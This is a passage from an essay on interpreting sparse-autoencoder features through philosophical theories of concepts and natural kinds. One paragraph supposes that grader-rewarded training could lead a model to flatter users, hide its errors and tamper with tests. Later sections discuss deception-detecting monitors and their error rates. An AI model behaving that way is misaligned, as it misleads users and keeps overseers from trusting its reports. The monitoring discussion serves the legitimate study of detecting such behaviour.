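SAEs might supply candidates for such words, because they need no labels. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) distinguish tasks in which a researcher starts with a concept from tasks in which the concept is the answer, and argue that SAEs are best at the second kind.

SAEs have done poorly at detecting known concepts and steering models with them. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers built on SAE features did no better than those built on a model's raw activity. This is unsurprising, since an SAE reconstructs that activity imperfectly and can only lose information. On AxBench, asking the model for a topic also worked better than steering it with an SAE.

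A feature that misses some examples of a concept would make a poor detector, but it can still help researchers find a true hypothesis. To learn what makes people click on news headlines, for example, researchers can train an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, select the features that best predict clicks, and have a language model label them. They can then test each label without the SAE, by marking which headlines fit it and comparing their clicks with those of the other headlines. Researchers have used a similar method on data about which chatbot answers people prefer, and found that people often preferred toxic answers.

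This division of labour is sensible, but it doesn't cover concepts that people lack. Peng, Movva and colleagues use "unknown" to mean only that the researcher couldn't have named the relevant concept beforehand, so it may be a familiar one, such as surprise. The labelling step would even tend to filter out unfamiliar concepts, because a feature that no short English phrase describes would get a poor label and fail the check. A researcher looking for non-human concepts would have to keep such features and test them some other way, perhaps by whether the concepts can be taught from examples.

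### Natural kinds

Whether a category marks a real division in the world is a separate question from whether people or models can use it. Philosophers call categories that mark real divisions *natural kinds*. Gold is the standard example. All gold atoms have 79 protons, which explains why samples of gold share a colour, density and melting point. We can therefore measure the melting point of one pure sample and expect other pure samples to match.

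Few categories have such a simple essence. From the 1980s, the philosopher Richard Boyd argued that a kind can instead be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of an underlying mechanism. Robins tend to share a shape, a song and a diet because they interbreed, inherit similar genes and live in similar conditions. A robin that can't sing is still a robin, since no single property in the cluster is essential.

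Boyd's account resembles the causal-theory standard, but it doesn't require anyone to know the mechanism that holds a kind together. People classified robins correctly long before they knew about genes. A model's feature could likewise track a kind that no person had noticed, even if the model had no information about the mechanism.

The account also helps with the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found. Boge cites the philosopher Cameron Buckner's division of predictive but inscrutable features into artefacts and real patterns that only non-human processing can detect. Both kinds can predict well on the data a network learned from. To tell them apart, a researcher can choose a property $g$ that played no part in training or in selecting the feature, and measure how much the feature's activity raises the probability of $g$:

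$$G=P(g\mid\text{feature active})-P(g)$$

Suppose that two features in a network that reads chest X-rays both predict an illness, and that nobody can see what either responds to. Let $g$ be an abnormal blood test that the network never had access to (the numbers are invented):

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35 |

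Feature 1 may respond to a mark left by the scanner that the first hospital used for its sickest patients. Feature 2 still predicts the blood test result under different conditions, as we would expect if a disease causes both the pattern and the abnormal result. It would be better evidence if a drug that acts on the suspected cause both removed the pattern and normalised the blood test, because a mechanism would then probably connect the two. We would then have good reason to think that Feature 2 represents a kind, even though no doctor had a word for it.

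The feature for words beginning with "coff" would fail, because knowing that a word begins with those letters doesn't help us predict whether the thing it names contains caffeine. The feature for coffee could pass, but features for Wednesday, odd numbers and things to save from a burning house would not. Meeting the standard can therefore support a claim that a feature represents something real, but we can't require every concept to meet it.

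The philosopher Carl Craver argued in 2009 that human interests help determine where one mechanism ends and another begins. For example, a doctor choosing a drug may need to separate two forms of a disease that an epidemiologist can reasonably treat as one. The world determines which properties occur together and why, but not how finely a researcher should divide them.

Some kinds that matter for safety may be found in models' own behaviour. Suppose training rewards a model whenever it satisfies a grader. The model might then flatter users, hide its errors and tamper with tests, and one feature might be active in all three cases. "Deception" would be a poor label for the feature, because flattery need not deceive anyone and some lies would not activate it. The behaviours would still form a cluster in Boyd's sense, because the same reward produces them. Developers could check this by retraining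 the model with a grader that penalises only flattery. If the model also hid its errors and tampered with tests less often, the feature would probably mark a real kind of behaviour that needs a new name.

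## Whether one theory of concepts is enough

Some features, such as those for odd numbers and for things to save from a fire, fail one standard but pass another. Psychologists had the same difficulty with people's concepts, and many no longer expect a single theory to explain them all.

### Why psychologists stopped looking for a single winner

For decades, supporters of each theory looked for results that its rivals couldn't explain. Typicality counted against definitions, the nine-item experiments counted against prototypes, and the disguised raccoon counted against any theory based on appearance. Each theory explained some findings well but not others. As Weiskopf (2008) points out in *The plurality of concepts*, the findings a theory can't explain refute it only if all concepts have the same structure.

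Some experiments suggest that one theory of concepts is not enough, because the same people use different kinds of knowledge for different tasks. Barbara Malt found in 1989 that people tended to classify typical items by comparing them with a prototype and atypical ones by comparing them with remembered examples. In a 1994 study by Bruce Whittlesea and colleagues, people relied on specific examples when they saw two items side by side on the page, and on general knowledge of the category when they saw the items in a column. Takashi Yamauchi and Arthur Markman taught people the same categories in two ways. Those who practised naming items remembered particular members, especially exceptions, while those who practised inferring missing properties learned something closer to a prototype.

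How people categorise things also depends on the subject matter and their expertise. *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton, 2024) describes an experiment in which a building's features changed step by step from those of a church to those of an art gallery. As people became less likely to call it a church, they became correspondingly more likely to call it an art gallery. When one animal's features were replaced with another's, people were reluctant to put the mixture in either category. According to Weiskopf, tree experts judge tall trees that aren't weedy to be the best examples of trees, whereas novices favour average ones. Hampton has long defended prototype theory, but concludes that concepts have too many functions for us to expect them to share a common structure.

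### Dropping the word "concept"

In *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, the philosopher Edouard Machery (2009) goes further and argues that concepts are not a natural kind. He defines a concept as a body of information that people retrieve by default for most kinds of higher thought. On this view, people typically have three such bodies of information about dogs: a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory. These contain different information and often feed different mental processes, so studying prototypes may reveal little about theories. Machery proposes that psychologists should stop using the word "concept", because it encourages them to look for a general theory that doesn't exist.

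Part of the evidence comes from a study in which people judged pairs of sentences such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Depending on the pair, between 20 and 80 per cent accepted both. Machery suggests that people used a theory of tomatoes for one sentence and a prototype for the other, but allows for other explanations. One is that "fruit" has a botanical and a culinary meaning, in which case people may have had a single concept of a tomato.

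The claim about separate processes is also open to doubt. In *A Response to Machery's Response*, Virtel agrees with the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini that there isn't enough evidence that prototypes and exemplars are used by different processes. Machery also reports that when people combine concepts, a single process seems to use prototypes, exemplars and theories, which gives the three something important in common.

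Psychologists may still need the word "concept" even if the processes are separate. Weiskopf (2020) argues in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts* that the visual system may also store prototypes, but that these can't combine freely with other thoughts or represent things nobody can see. Without the word "concept", it is hard to distinguish them from the prototypes people reason with. Interpretability researchers need the same distinction. An early layer of an image model might contain a good summary of how fur looks, but calling that summary a prototype wouldn't tell us whether the model can use it to infer anything about dogs.

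### Several kinds of concept

Weiskopf accepts most of Machery's evidence but keeps the word "concept". On this pluralist view, a concept is any mental representation that people use to categorise and infer, and that can combine with others into larger thoughts. Prototypes, exemplars and causal models all fit this definition. A cat owner has memories of particular cats, a summary of what cats are like and beliefs about why they purr. Whichever of these the owner retrieves for a task is their concept of a cat at that moment, so nobody has a single, fixed concept of a cat.

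Machery replies that these similarities are superficial. People store all three in long-term memory, for example, but probably by different rules. In *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds*, Taylor (2018) argues that the two sides are at an impasse because they disagree about how much the members of a natural kind must share, and in how much detail. Taylor concludes that there is no definite answer to whether concepts are a natural kind.

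Prediction is a more serious problem for pluralism. If people have several kinds of concept, a pluralist can explain almost any result afterwards by saying they used the kind that fits it. Machery admits that every theory with several processes has this problem, including the one Machery prefers, unless it specifies when each process operates and what happens when two conflict. The experiments by Malt and others partly address this by linking the kind of knowledge people use to the task. But Weiskopf describes these links as statistical, so they don't determine what a person will do in every case.

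### One concept with several parts

Hybrid theories treat different kinds of knowledge as parts of a single concept. The concept of a grandmother might include grey hair, which helps people recognise one quickly, and being the mother of a parent, which settles doubtful cases. This explains why people readily accept that a young-looking woman with a grandchild is a grandmother.

Machery proposes two conditions for counting pieces of knowledge as parts of one concept. Retrieving one piece should make the others easier to retrieve, and when two pieces give conflicting answers, people should let one overrule the other. The grandmother case seems to meet the second condition, but Machery thinks the tomato case doesn't. Machery also objects that if people use only one part at a time, it makes no difference whether we call the parts one concept or several. Collin Rice tries to combine hybrid theories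 with pluralism in *Concepts as Pluralistic Hybrids*. Rice replies to Machery that the parts are active together and merge before any further process uses them.

Researchers could apply Machery's conditions to a model. Suppose one feature tracks whether an animal looks like a raccoon and another tracks whether its parents were raccoons. Researchers could turn each feature up to see whether the other becomes more active, then give the model stories in which appearance and parentage conflict. If the model's answers consistently follow parentage, the features behave like parts of one concept. If the model treats "raccoon" and "skunk" as equally good answers, they behave more like two concepts.

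### Combining similarity and causes

Bloch-Mullins thinks that hybrid theories and pluralism both wrongly assume that each older theory fully explains some cases, so that we only need to put the theories together. A hybrid made of separate parts still has the gaps of each, because similarity can't determine which properties matter, and causal knowledge can't determine, for example, how much eye-rolling makes someone a teenager.

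In Bloch-Mullins's integrated model, causal knowledge and goals determine which properties matter, and similarity determines the acceptable range for each. People also compare the causal links themselves. For example, two teenagers are alike partly because hormones make both slam doors. The acceptable ranges also depend on the alternatives. In one experiment, people judged two small black discs to be more alike when a third disc beside them was larger. Bloch-Mullins predicts that such contrasts will also affect categories whose causes people understand.

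One worry is that similarity in this broad sense could explain any category. Bloch-Mullins replies that the model still has to specify which properties people compare and against what background. But the model doesn't specify whether people set the ranges with prototypes, exemplars or both, so pluralism could return. Some categories, such as the dot patterns that people learn to sort in experiments, also have no causal story, so the integrated model has the same limit as the causal-theory standard.

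Edwards (2010), in *Unity amidst heterogeneity in theories of concepts*, suggests another way to keep a unified theory, by separating which concept something is from how the mind stores and processes it. Similarly, two features of a network could both be about coffee even if one worked like a prototype and the other belonged to a causal theory.

### What interpretability methods assume

*What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) sorts theories of concepts by their mathematics instead of their psychology. This makes it easier to see which theory an interpretability method assumes.

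Concepts that have definitions form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two concepts have a narrowest concept that covers both and a broadest one that falls under both. The more properties a concept requires, the fewer things it covers. Researchers assume this structure when they arrange features into hierarchies or give them logical labels such as "Sky OR Blue". In a lattice, if every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C. Hampton found that people don't always follow this rule. They agree that a child's car seat is a chair and that a chair is furniture, but not that a car seat is furniture. A hierarchy of features that matched everyday concepts might therefore have to break the rule that a parent feature is active whenever one of its child features is.

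Prototype and exemplar theories use a *similarity space*, where the distance between two things shows how different they are. Clustering, the monosemanticity score and concept activation vectors all depend on such a space. Steering with a fixed vector does too, and it assumes that the same step has much the same meaning from any starting point.

The third structure comes from the nineteenth-century philosopher Hermann Lotze, who argued that a concept is a rule for how properties fit together, not a sum of them. An animal's way of breathing, for example, has to suit its way of moving. In a space of properties, such a rule can define a curve or surface, as $x^2+y^2=1$ defines a circle. Methods that look for concept manifolds, including block-sparse featurizers, assume something similar. An ordinary SAE rewrites activity as a sum of features, which may be why it breaks curved concepts into pieces.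 Otsuka links this functional approach to the theory theory, because the rule captures knowledge about which properties go together. But an equation between two properties doesn't show which is the cause, so finding a curve isn't enough to meet the causal-theory standard.

The last approach defines a concept by what stays the same when things change. Let $g$ be a change to an input $x$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the model's representation of $x$. The representation is *invariant* if the change makes no difference to it, and *equivariant* if it changes in a matching way, written $\psi(g)$:

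$$\text{invariant: }\phi(g(x))=\phi(x)\qquad\text{equivariant: }\phi(g(x))=\psi(g)\,\phi(x)$$

To test for invariance, researchers can translate a passage about coffee into German and check that the coffee feature still responds. They also need to test changes that should affect the response, such as replacing coffee with tea, because a feature that is active on every word would pass any invariance test. Otsuka models the changes as a mathematical group, so each one must be reversible. Rotating a picture can be undone exactly, but translation can be undone only roughly.

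The circle of weekdays shows how much the choice of structure can matter. Moving one day forward should rotate the point by a seventh of a turn and leave its distance from the centre unchanged. The vector from Wednesday to Thursday therefore represents "one day later" only when it starts from Wednesday. If a researcher adds it to Monday on a circle of radius 1, the result is a point about 0.63 from the centre, and the nearest day is Sunday rather than Tuesday.

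### Comparing the standards

Otsuka also distinguishes using concepts to describe data from using them to make inferences beyond it. A structure can suit one use but not the other, so Otsuka recommends stating the criteria before evaluating a model of concepts. Williams and colleagues make a related argument about neural networks. They doubt that a network has one true division into parts, and suggest judging each proposed division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This pluralism about methods doesn't depend on Weiskopf's pluralism about minds, because researchers might need different tests for different purposes even if a model stored all its concepts in the same way.

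The table compares the six standards by what they measure, where they go wrong and which purpose they suit best.

| Standard | What it measures | What it wrongly accepts | What it wrongly rejects | Best purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | How alike the activating inputs are | A "coffee" feature that responds to the letters "coff" | Things to save from a fire | Labelling, as a first check |
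| Prototype | Whether typical members activate the feature more strongly | A feature that responds more to common words | A feature for odd numbers that responds equally to all of them | Labelling, where readers will treat activation as a matter of degree |
| Exemplar | Whether similarity to known examples classifies new ones | Information that the model never uses | A concept whose new members resemble none of the known ones | Detecting varied examples |
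| Basic level | How much the category reveals about its members' other properties | A group of birds and angels that share wings and feathers | Useful concepts that are broader or narrower, such as animal and robin | Labelling, to choose how specific a label should be |
| Functional role | Whether changing the feature changes how the model uses the concept | A direction that has an effect only when researchers force it | A feature with backups that do the same work | Steering |
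| Causal theory | Whether the feature responds to causes and supports inferences about them | A memorised link between a cause and its effect | Concepts without causes, such as Wednesday | Predicting behaviour in new conditions |

The purposes in the last column need different evidence. A label has to fit what people mean by the word. A detector can group things that look nothing alike, as long as it finds new cases and raises few false alarms. Steering requires evidence of what changing the feature does, including any unwanted effects. Predicting behaviour in new conditions is harder because properties that occurred together in the old conditions may no longer do so. A feature that tracks the cause is more likely to keep working there than one that tracks a familiar sign of it.

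Many practical tasks combine these purposes. A deception monitor is a detector, but it also needs to pass causal tests because it has to work on untested kinds of lie. Adding another standard helps only if it catches errors that the others miss. For example, the "coff" feature could pass both a careless coherence test and a careless steering test, because its inputs have similar spelling and turning it down would probably make the model use the word "coffee" less. Another measure of similarity would be much less useful than testing whether the feature helps the model infer that someone who drank espresso at midnight will sleep badly.

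### Choosing the test afterwards

Researchers with several standards may be tempted to try them all and report only the one that a feature passes. Suppose a worthless feature has a 5 per cent chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent. Its chance of passing at least one of six is $1-0.95^6$, or about 26 per cent. Most tests also come in several versions, with different encoders, layers or steering strengths. With three versions of each, the chance rises to $1-0.95^{18}$, or about 60 per cent. The results of real tests are correlated, so the true figures would be lower, but probably still well above 5 per cent.

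Machery's worry about explaining results after the fact also applies to features. A pluralist can reply that a feature's purpose determines its test, and that researchers can fix both before they inspect the feature. They would use one set of conversations to find a candidate feature, then write down its purpose, the test and the passing score. Then they would run the test on new conversations and report the result even if the feature failed.

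The standard a feature must meet also depends partly on what it is used for. Suppose a deception feature flags 90 per cent of lies and 1 per cent of honest messages. If one message in 1,000 is a lie, then 100,000 messages contain 100 lies. The feature flags 90 of them, along with 999 honest messages, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. That may be good enough for choosing which conversations a person should read, but not for shutting down a model automatically.

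This reply works only if the purpose is specific. Researchers who say only that they want to "understand the model" could justify almost any test. Choosing a test in advance also doesn't make it a good one. A coherence test that can't distinguish coffee from "coff" will make the same mistake no matter when researchers chose it.

Discovery is a harder case because researchers often use SAEs to find features they couldn't have described beforehand, so they can't fix a label first. They can still explore one part of the data freely, propose a label and a use, and test them on the rest, as long as they choose the test before looking at that data. If the feature fails and they revise the label, they need fresh data for the next test.

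A feature may be properly tested for one purpose and then used for another. For example, a feature labelled "deception" might pass a test of whether its label helps people understand a set of transcripts, and a developer might later use it to trigger an alarm. The developer would have to test it again, because the earlier result doesn't show how many lies the alarm would miss.
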